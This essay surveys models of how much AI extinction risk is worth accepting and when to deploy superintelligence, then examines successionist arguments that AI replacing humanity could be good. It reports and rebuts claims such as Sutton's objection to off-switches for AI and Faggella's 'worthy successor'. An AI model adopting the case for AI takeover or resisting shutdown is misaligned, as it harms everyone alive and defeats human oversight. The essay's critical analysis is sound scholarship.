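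The model also treats deployment as a single event. But companies release one system after another, and Häggström warns that the risks people accept for each release add up.

### If the choice is now or never

All these limits are for someone who can wait. If humanity had to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it, the comparison would be between two whole futures. Building gives the longer expected future if the transition risk is below

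1 − (expected future without AI ÷ expected future with successful AI).

Suppose the hazard without AI is a constant 1% per century, which by Thorstad's formula gives a future worth 99 centuries. The acceptable risk then depends on how much safer a successful AI would make the world:

| Hazard per century after success | Future after success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 110 centuries | 10% |
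| 0.5% | 199 centuries | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 90% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 centuries | 99% |

The highest extinction risk that would be justified ranges from 10% to 99% across the four rows, and nobody knows which row is right. That limit depends just as much on humanity's prospects without AI. If humanity had a 5% chance of lasting a million centuries without AI, its expected future would be about 50,000 centuries. None of the four rows would then justify any risk, although a successful AI that brought a million centuries would still justify a risk of up to 95%.

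The result differs greatly from Binder's rule. In the last row, a person who must choose now or never should accept a risk of up to 99%. If the same person can wait while the transition risk falls by 10% a year, the limit is about 0.1%. The option to try later accounts for all of this roughly thousandfold difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, reject the now-or-never choice for this reason. They think the real choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly. Some of the people who would have to slow down also want the option. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, chief scientists at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories of a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A July 2026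 essay goes further and recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Both proposals imply that there is not yet a way to slow down and that governments would have to create one.

Bostrom also suggests that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban, especially under a tightly enforced global agreement, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. Each new group of leaders may find its own reasons for delay if its members are healthy and in no hurry. Aaronson's example of nuclear power is a partial precedent, since regulation made the technology so expensive that it stayed rare in many countries without a formal ban. A pause could also make the eventual transition more dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies trained no new models, AI capabilities might leap suddenly when the pause ended.

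Even a small chance that a delay becomes a permanent ban can cancel the benefit of waiting. Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and falls by a tenth each year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Waiting about 23 years raises the chance of success from 90% to 97%, but if a permanent ban counts as a total loss, a 7% chance of one cancels that gain. If the transition risk is 50% today, waiting is still better unless the chance of a permanent ban is above about 47%. The possibility of a permanent ban is therefore a serious argument against waiting for people who think that AI is only moderately dangerous and that a future without it is worthless. It is a much weaker argument for anyone who thinks that AI is very dangerous or that humanity could live well for a long time without it.

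### What delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparently powerful argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. If it ran human minds on computers powered by those stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

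Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of just one billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. This holds for someone who adds up the value of all possible lives and gives lives in the far future the same weight as present ones, but a person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion.

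The ten-million-year figure counts only the benefits that humanity would miss by starting late, not the chance that something else kills everyone in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so a one-point improvement in AI safety justifies a delay of about ten years. If it is 0.01% a year, the same improvement justifies a delay of about a century. Bostrom advises minimising existential risk from every source, and Binder's model is one way to follow that advice.

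The large figure also assumes that success brings a very long future. If a civilisation with superintelligence still faced a 1% extinction risk every century, its expected future would be about 10,000 years, and 1% of that is a century. Thorstad's pessimism weakens the case for a very long delay, although a century is still much longer than most proposed pauses.

### Why a pessimist might still wait

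Binder's rule depends on the yearly background hazard, which can be small even when the long-run outlook is hopeless. A hazard of 20% per century is about 0.22% per year. If safety improvements cut the transition risk by 10% a year, the best time to deploy is when that risk has fallen to about 2%. Aaronson's figure is also 2%, though he did not derive it this way.

We can also turn the rule round and ask how fast safety must improve for waiting to pay. The transition risk has to fall by more than λ(1 − *p*)/*p* a year:

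| Background hazard | Needed if transition risk is 10% | Needed if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.9% a year | 0.1% a year |
| 20% per century | 2% a year | 0.2% a year |
| 1% a year | 9% a year | 1% a year |

In the middle row, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk from 10% to below 9.8%. If the transition risk is 50%, an even smaller reduction is enough. A person can therefore be deeply pessimistic about humanity's long-term survival and still have good reason to oppose deploying superintelligence this year.

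The weak point is the rate of improvement, which is a guess because nobody can observe the transition risk directly. The rate also depends on how people use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that spends all of its 12-month lead on a pause and moves its research computing power to safety. Its safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Knowledge from an early pause protects more of the later development, but some of it loses its value as the systems change. Stronger models may make the research more productive if the company waits, but it then goes through the earlier dangers without the extra protection. Pausing later is better only if stronger models do speed up the research and the early findings would have gone out of date.

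People can also make waiting safer by reducing the background hazard. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends work on AI safety and governance together with "differential technological development", or advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. If better defences against pandemics and fewer nuclear weapons cut the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the limit in Binder's example would fall from 1% to 0.5%. Humanity could then spend about seven more years on safety work before deploying AI.

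## Models weighing AI risk against the deaths of people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, so at that rate nearly two billion would die during a thirty-year wait for safer AI. The wait can still look almost harmless if the only goal is to keep the species alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead works out when to launch superintelligence if we count only the interests of people who already exist.

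Bostrom starts from the point that everyone now alive will die anyway, and adds that aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He therefore compares building AI to risky surgery, rejecting the common comparison to Russian roulette. His patient has severe heart disease and will probably live only a few more months without an operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient also has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon. The arithmetic does not settle the moral question of whether anyone may choose such an operation on behalf of all humanity.

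### The 97% threshold

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. He puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

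(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This result depends on the size of the gain. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

Bostrom's simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%. He has said he does not mean it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. In a note to readers, he also advises against fixating on the numbers. He had planned a second analysis that would count future generations, but set it aside for later work that "might never get done". Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for hurrying "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He writes that Bostrom's paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

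### Waiting for safer AI

In the next model, people can delay the launch while safety research lowers the transition risk. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to (λ − μ)/(λ + δ), the previous section's formula with individual death rates in place of extinction hazards. The yearly death rate is 2.5% (1/40) before launch (λ) and 0.07% after a successful launch (μ). If safety improves by 10% a year (δ), people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's main example. As Binder warned in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, people who care mainly about their own survival should accept riskier gambles.

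Suppose the transition risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Launching now gives an average life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910 years, even though 21% of people die before the launch. Waiting longer than that lowers average life expectancy, because the additional deaths outweigh the gain in safety.

Bostrom's formula gives these waits for other starting points:

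| Transition risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly. If research is very slow, a long wait is worthwhile only if the risk is extreme. The 97% limit on acceptable risk applies only to people who can never build AI later if they decline now. With the same lifespans at stake, people who can wait should turn down a 20% risk if research is reducing it by 10% a year.

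### Impatience, better lives and diminishing value

Many people care less about benefits the further away they are, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years of life today, and an average of 40 more is worth about 18. The now-or-never limit then falls from 97% to 44%, so more than half of the apparent willingness to risk extinction comes from counting distant centuries in full.

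Life might also be better after a successful launch, and extra years might be worth less to people who already expect many. The table shows the effects when the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year:

| What the model counts | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | 25% | 6.7 years |
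| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, diminishing value of extra years | 21% | About 8 years |

Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Bostrom treats each added year of life as worth less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He uses estimates from health economics, which imply that doubling someone's remaining years makes them about 1.7 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. But these estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and we don't know whether the same pattern holds for a life of 1,400 years.

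### A pause once the system exists

The models described so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom, however, expects progress to be fastest once researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore divides the period after AGI becomes possible into a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and a long period in which little improves.

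The formula shows why this favours a short pause. In the model that counts only years of life, people should accept a risk of only about 1% while safety is improving by 90% a year, but up to 69% once the improvement slows to 1% a year. The best pause therefore ends at about the time safety stops improving rapidly, typically after some months or a few years.

Bostrom also considers tests that give information about how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best policy is usually to launch within a year or two but to wait longer if the system keeps failing, so tests help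 only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

If people can also speed up the work before AGI, hurrying often comes out best. In one case where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now. Bostrom sums up the possible practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

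This advice is risky if nobody can be relied on to slow down at the end. A company that rushes to AGI and then deploys it immediately, for fear of its rivals, gives up the early safety research without gaining the later burst of it. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, but notes that any lead is currently only a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, and that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later. He does not think his models support any particular policy on their own.

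### Priority for the old and the badly off

The best launch date varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone with ten years left and 14 years for someone with seventy. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

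Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick may not live to see a later one. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he finds that this does not fully make up for their shorter lives. Concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since old people worry about their grandchildren and young people about their grandparents.

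The case for an earlier launch would be weaker if about seventy years of life were enough for anyone, because the old would have little to gain and a failed launch would deprive the young of years they had reason to expect. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view, partly because old age might be much more enjoyable in good health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

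### Problems with the lifespan estimates

The 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of a world population of 8 billion. An average remaining life of 40 years is compatible with this lower rate because most deaths come late in life. In Bostrom's model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year, so far too many people die in the first decade.

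With a death rate of 0.8%, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait from a 50% starting risk rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The best wait would actually be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The correction also matters less if people discount the future at 3% and expect life to be twice as good after launch. The acceptable risk is then about 16% and the best wait about 11 years, because impatience for the better life gives people another reason to launch sooner.

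Progress against ageing without superintelligence would also weaken the case for haste. If ordinary medicine raised average remaining life to 200 years, the now-or-never limit would still be 86%. But if the risk started at 50%, the best wait would be about 24 years, and the risk at launch would be 4%. If medicine alone could provide 1,400 years, the hope of a longer life would not justify any risk.

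Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. He treats such progress as a variation on his model and does not estimate how likely it is. Progress against ageing has been slow so far, but faster research would help people now alive without risking everyone's death, and it could use AI less powerful than superintelligence.

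Aligned AI also might not deliver such long lives. Suppose it has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 more years, and they otherwise live another 40. The average is 176 years, so the now-or-never limit is still 77%. But if people discount the future at 3% a year, the limit falls to about 7%. A small chance of such a long life therefore justifies a large gamble only for people who value distant centuries about as much as the present.

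A delay before treatments reach people makes less difference. If death rates stayed the same for twenty years after launch and then fell as Bostrom assumes, the simple limit would drop only from 97% to 95%. The possibility of lives worse than death would make more difference. If a launch had a 10% chance of leaving everyone with 1,400 miserable years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the acceptable risk of extinction would fall to 77%.

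### Economic growth and longer lives

Bostrom concentrates on lifespan, whereas economists usually start with how much richer AI might make people. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year. On these assumptions, society should keep using it only while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). In the United States, the ratio is about six, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

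The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further consumption. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and it is best to use AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. When γ is 2, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead, society should not use it at all in either case.

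Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, which makes it easier to compare with Bostrom's. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can add only so much wellbeing. Longer lives can justify a larger risk. The model assumes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones describes this gain as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change people's chances of being alive.

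Life extension accounts for most of the 29% and 26.5% in the last column. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. Adding the 1% death rate makes the future worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, which justifies a risk of up to 25% (1 − 50/67) even if nobody becomes any richer.

Jones's model also counts people not yet born. Giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also makes people live longer, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation shares the benefit. In a simpler example, where AI permanently doubles everyone's lifespan and the number of births stays the same, a risk of up to 50% is worth taking.

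This apparent argument for gambling out of concern for future generations assumes that people who reject AI now will never get longer lives by any other means. If they could launch a safer system a century later, only the generations in between would miss out on longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while its risk can still be lowered. Houlden added pauses to the model in ‘The AI Dilemma’, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pauses are worthwhile.

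### A much lower limit

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare an economy growing at 1.75% a year under human control with one growing at up to 40% a year after AI takes over all important decisions. In the AI-run economy, people become enormously rich if the AI is well aligned and stays that way, but everyone dies at once if it is misaligned.

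In their main example, growth after the takeover is 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. It rises to 45% when γ is 1, and falls to about 0.001% when γ is 2. In the main example, they would accept an AI certain to cause extinction eventually only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, they would never accept it.

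These limits are much lower than Jones's, partly because of how Growiec and Prettner measure the value of present life. They set wellbeing at zero when consumption falls to a minimum level. Their published limits match a starting point at which people consume 47,000 times that minimum. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times for Jones. People are then already so close to the highest possible wellbeing that AI can add almost nothing to it.

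Using Jones's figure of six in the main example, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% limit therefore depends on an implausibly high value of present life as well as on risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner caution that γ may not describe how much extinction risk humanity should accept, because economists normally use it to study how people spread their spending over time.

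Much of the remaining disagreement is about life extension. Growiec and Prettner compare Jones's fall in mortality to a reduction in the background risk of extinction, and reply that misaligned AI is far more dangerous than the risks it might remove. This does not answer Jones, though it is a good reply to someone who wants AI to protect the species. A person's yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. If AI lowered individual death rates by half a percentage point, and this reduced the discount rate from 3% to 2.5%, an extinction risk of about 17% would be acceptable under Growiec and Prettner's own model.

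The main results for a choice between launching now and never launching are:

| Model | What success brings | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 more years instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom, with 3% discounting | The same | 44% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, γ = 1.5 | 30% growth | 0.28% |
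| The same, with Jones's value of life | 30% growth | About 16% |

All these limits assume that people can decide only once. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% should refuse to launch now under the assumptions in every row except the first. Even under Bostrom's assumptions, that person should wait if safety is improving by 10% a year.

### Paying for safety

The models give more similar results for spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even when γ is 1, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy growing at 30% a year, it would take people about seven years to get back to the consumption level they had given up.

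Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion while counting only people now alive. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In his main example, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for ten years to cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Across millions of simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of output, but it is zero in about a third of them, usually because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

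Spending on safety research could also shorten the wait that Bostrom's model recommends. If it raised the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50%, the best wait with a starting risk of 50% would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 3%. Average life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to 1,230. Someone who wants AI mainly to save people now alive therefore has a strong reason to pay for safety research before accepting a more dangerous launch.

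## Arguments that AI would be the better future

The models of acceptable risk described so far treat human extinction as the end of everything valuable. Successionists disagree, because machines could carry on after the last human died. If the machines' future were as good as ours or better, extinction would destroy far less value than those models assume, though the eight billion people now alive would still lose their lives.

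### Machines as humanity's children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this idea its best-known image in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec expected intelligent machines to inherit human knowledge and culture, outgrow their makers and eventually go on without them. As premises, the argument runs:

1. What matters most about humanity is its minds and their achievements, not its genes.
2. Intelligent machines will inherit those achievements and take them further.
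3. Parents should be glad when their children surpass them.
4. So people should be glad if machines take their place.

Premise 3 is true of most families, but parents are usually glad because they know the child and see something good in the child's life. They would not be glad to hear that a brilliant child was going to kill them. Premise 2 depends on what counts as inheriting. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher at a major AI company who was content for humans to die out, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A library also preserves human writing, but one that nobody could ever read again would be a poor substitute for humanity.

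Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, makes the more modest claim that creating artificial beings with some human-like qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. That continuity would be a comfort if humanity were dying out anyway, but it is not a reason to prefer artificial offspring to human descendants, who would also provide it.

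Moravec also thought that people might transfer their minds into machines, which is a different hope. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the word "successionism" hides the difference. Many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from our biological species, but they want to become those posthumans themselves. They hope that an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres regards this as another way of wanting humanity to go extinct.

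Whether uploading counts as human survival depends partly on whether an uploaded mind would be the same person or only a copy, and on what happens to everyone who can't or won't upload. A biologist whom Vox met expected only a select group to make the transition. People who hope to become posthuman need to live long enough to change, so an AI that killed everyone would end that hope. Only someone who would accept replacement by a separate kind of being can find any consolation in that outcome.

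### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

In an interview, Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked the reinforcement learning pioneer to explain his views on succession. Sutton gave four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that gives it a unified point of view, and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
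4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries that disagreed about how to run the world still agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Limiting AI would be much harder, because it is more profitable and easier to hide, but it would not require countries to agree about everything else.

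The fourth step fits the relationship between humans and chimpanzees better than it fits human societies, where the cleverest people are rarely in charge. Power depends on laws, how many people are on each side and what people want, as well as on intelligence. A superintelligence that wanted to act on humans' behalf might continue to do so, although keeping it that way for thousands of years would be difficult.

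Even if all four steps are right, they do not imply extinction, because Sutton's conclusion includes augmented humans. They also do not imply a date. Succession in five hundred years would fit the argument as well as succession in ten, so it gives nobody a reason to accept a risk of extinction this decade. Someone who is sure that succession will come is free to concentrate on making it go well. Sutton himself says the possible outcomes include bad ones as well as good ones.

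### Whether to welcome it

Sutton also claims that people should think positively about succession. In the abstract of his talk at a mathematics institute, *The future of AI*, he describes AI as possibly the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that, if so, people should embrace it. But inevitable changes can be bad. The Sun, for example, will inevitably grow too hot for life on Earth. Sutton's argument therefore also needs the premise that the next big step will be a good one, which the abstract leaves out.

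Sutton offered Patel some better reasons. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building one would be a triumph. It would also begin a new age in the history of the universe, because designers who understood intelligence could improve it deliberately, whereas living things reproduce without understanding how they work. Sutton ranks this change with the appearance of stars, planets and life. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

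The first of these is a reason to build an intelligent machine, but not to give it control of the world. Reproduction and design differ less than they seem to, because engineers train current AI systems without understanding in detail how they work. Sutton expects future systems to learn mainly from their own experience, in which case designers would determine even less of their behaviour.

Patel replied to the last reason that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of revolution was coming. Kinship is not enough either, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. Patel wanted people to give AI good values, as they try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to give, but he agreed that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This concession is important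 because an AI that killed everyone would impose the change on all of them, and so would a company that took that risk without their consent.

Sutton also objects to controlling AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If such systems are conscious, he has a point. But developers can also avoid enslaving an AI by not building it, and if they can't yet make one that is both safe and free, they have a moral reason to wait.

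### Shiller's case for better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in 2017, gives the most careful argument for replacing humanity on purpose. It has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human flaws such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
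3. If we can make future lives much better at little cost to ourselves, we should, even if different beings come to exist as a result.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.

Shiller concludes that once all this is possible, we should engineer our own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or people could have artificial children instead of biological ones. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He argues that this would be the "good and decent" choice, but does not claim that it is a strict duty or that anyone should lose the right to have children.

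The third premise is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller supports it with a principle that most people accept, that we should not enrich ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations, for example by causing severe climate change. Our choices affect which people are born, so the victims of climate change may owe their existence to the policies that caused it. We therefore cannot explain the wrong by saying that they would have been better off under different policies. Shiller thinks we must explain it by saying that we chose a future with less well-being over one with more, and the same explanation would favour replacing humans with happier beings.

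Another possible explanation is that we owe any people who come to exist a decent chance of a good life, but have no duty to create the happiest possible beings. On that view, ruining the climate wrongs the people who have to live in it, but a future of reasonably happy humans wrongs nobody, because the artificial beings who might have taken their place never exist.

Shiller answers three other objections:

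- **Imperfection makes life valuable.** Designers could give artificial beings whatever obstacles are good for them, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery.
- **Technology could improve humans instead.** Starting from scratch is probably easier than repairing bodies and minds that evolution did not design for happiness, and humans would still need a great deal of food and space.
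- **Humans add to the world's diversity.** Artificial beings could be far more diverse, and a small number of humans could remain for diversity's sake.

The last answer undermines the case for extinction, because it shows that the benefits hardly depend on humans dying out. Humans and artificial beings might compete for land on Earth, but on Bostrom's figure of 10 trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, leaving humanity the Sun would deprive an artificial civilisation of only one ten-trillionth of its stars. Anyone who can design perfectly benevolent beings can presumably also design them to leave the Sun to humans. Forethought, a research group, suggests a bargain of this kind, in which present human values govern the nearby region of space while distant regions go to whatever is most valuable.

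Shiller's argument does not depend on human prospects being hopeless, since it would support replacing humanity even if we could last for a billion years. But it does not justify gambling with extinction now, because it assumes that designers can precisely control what artificial minds are like, and they lack that control if an AI kills everyone by accident, and because the sudden death of everyone alive is not a small sacrifice.

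### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". Sutner, a technology journalist, quotes Faggella's definition, an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". According to Vox, Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. His argument is roughly this:

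1. Consciousness, which makes experience and moral value possible, may be rarer and more precious than anything else there is.
2. AI may be able to carry it much further than humans can, and to have experiences better than any of ours.
3. We should want whatever spreads it furthest.
4. So we should let such an AI take over, even if humans die out.

An AI that was clever and durable but felt nothing would not meet this high standard, because it would put the flame out. Greater ability does not by itself bring greater moral value, although the word "subsequently" in the definition suggests that it does. A gifted adult does not matter more than a small child, and an indestructible machine with no experiences might not matter at all. The successor could therefore be worthy only if it were conscious.

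There is no agreed test for whether an AI is conscious. The right kind of program could be conscious if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, but perhaps no computer could be if it depends on something about living brains. Shiller argues that a creature with artificial neurons that did the same job as natural ones, in the same arrangement, would behave as we do, and that we would then have considerable reason to think it had experiences too. That is a fairly good argument about a copy of a brain, but a much weaker one about a superintelligence that works in some other way. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that current AI systems have nothing like them, and that artificial minds may not need them.

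The essay also suggests that AI successors would be more acceptable if they were clearly separate individuals, since millions of copies of one system might be more like a hive mind than a nation. They would also need to care about things such as art and philosophy. Almost any goal would lead to some curiosity. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would study physics to build better machines for making them, but it would have no such use for music.

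If people wrongly assume that AI systems feel nothing, they may treat them terribly, but they could later discover the mistake and correct it. If they wrongly assume that AI systems can feel and let them replace humanity, there may be nobody left to feel anything or to discover the mistake. Anyone who took Faggella's standard seriously would want to understand consciousness much better before letting a successor take over, which is a reason to go slowly.

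Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* finds a contradiction in treating humans as an expendable stepping stone while insisting that conscious beings have an important part to play in the universe. These views don't quite contradict each other, because someone can value all minds equally and still expect better ones. But anyone who thinks consciousness is precious has to count the deaths of the eight billion conscious people who would be lost.

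### Whether an AI takeover would preserve the value of the future

Some utilitarians, who aim to maximise well-being whoever has it, make an argument that does not depend on finding a worthy successor. They object to the usual reason for delaying AI, which is that extinction would destroy an astronomically large future:

1. Extinction is astronomically bad mainly because it would prevent a vast number of worthwhile future lives.
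2. If AI wiped out humanity, AI systems could still build a civilisation across many galaxies, with just as many worthwhile lives.
3. An impartial person gives human lives no extra weight for being human.
4. So extinction by AI would not be astronomically bad, although it would be terrible for the people who died.

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing to build an AI civilisation. Some utilitarians conclude that AI risk matters mainly because it threatens people now alive. Those people might also benefit from AI medicine, so these utilitarians think delay is harder to justify than longtermists suppose.

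The second premise is only that this outcome is possible, but the conclusion requires it to be likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI systems would be conscious and, if so, a 50% chance that they would create lives about as good as human ones. If their future is otherwise worthless, its expected value is a quarter that of a human future of the same size. Defenders reply that our uncertainty is symmetrical, because an AI civilisation could also be far better than ours. A 10% chance of a future ten times as good as the human one would make their expected values equal.

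That reply wrongly compares an accidental AI civilisation with a universe reserved for biological humans. A humanity that survived could also create vast numbers of happy artificial minds, after learning which systems are conscious and what makes their lives go well. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to keep the universe for humans alone. They fear that rushing to build AI would leave it empty of value, so they think caution serves the distant future as well as people alive today.

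*A case against successionism for galaxy-brain Gavin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to persuade an imaginary impartial reader with the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. It argues that humanity is the product of a very long process of improvement that began in the primordial soup, whereas an AI that destroyed us would have improved itself only briefly and might well stagnate. This is weak evidence, for much the same reason that Gott's rule is. It ignores what we would know about the AI, including that it had defeated all of humanity.

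### Loyalty to humanity

Many successionists suspect their opponents are prejudiced. In 2015, according to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The charge is that preferring humans because they are human resembles preferring people of one's own race.

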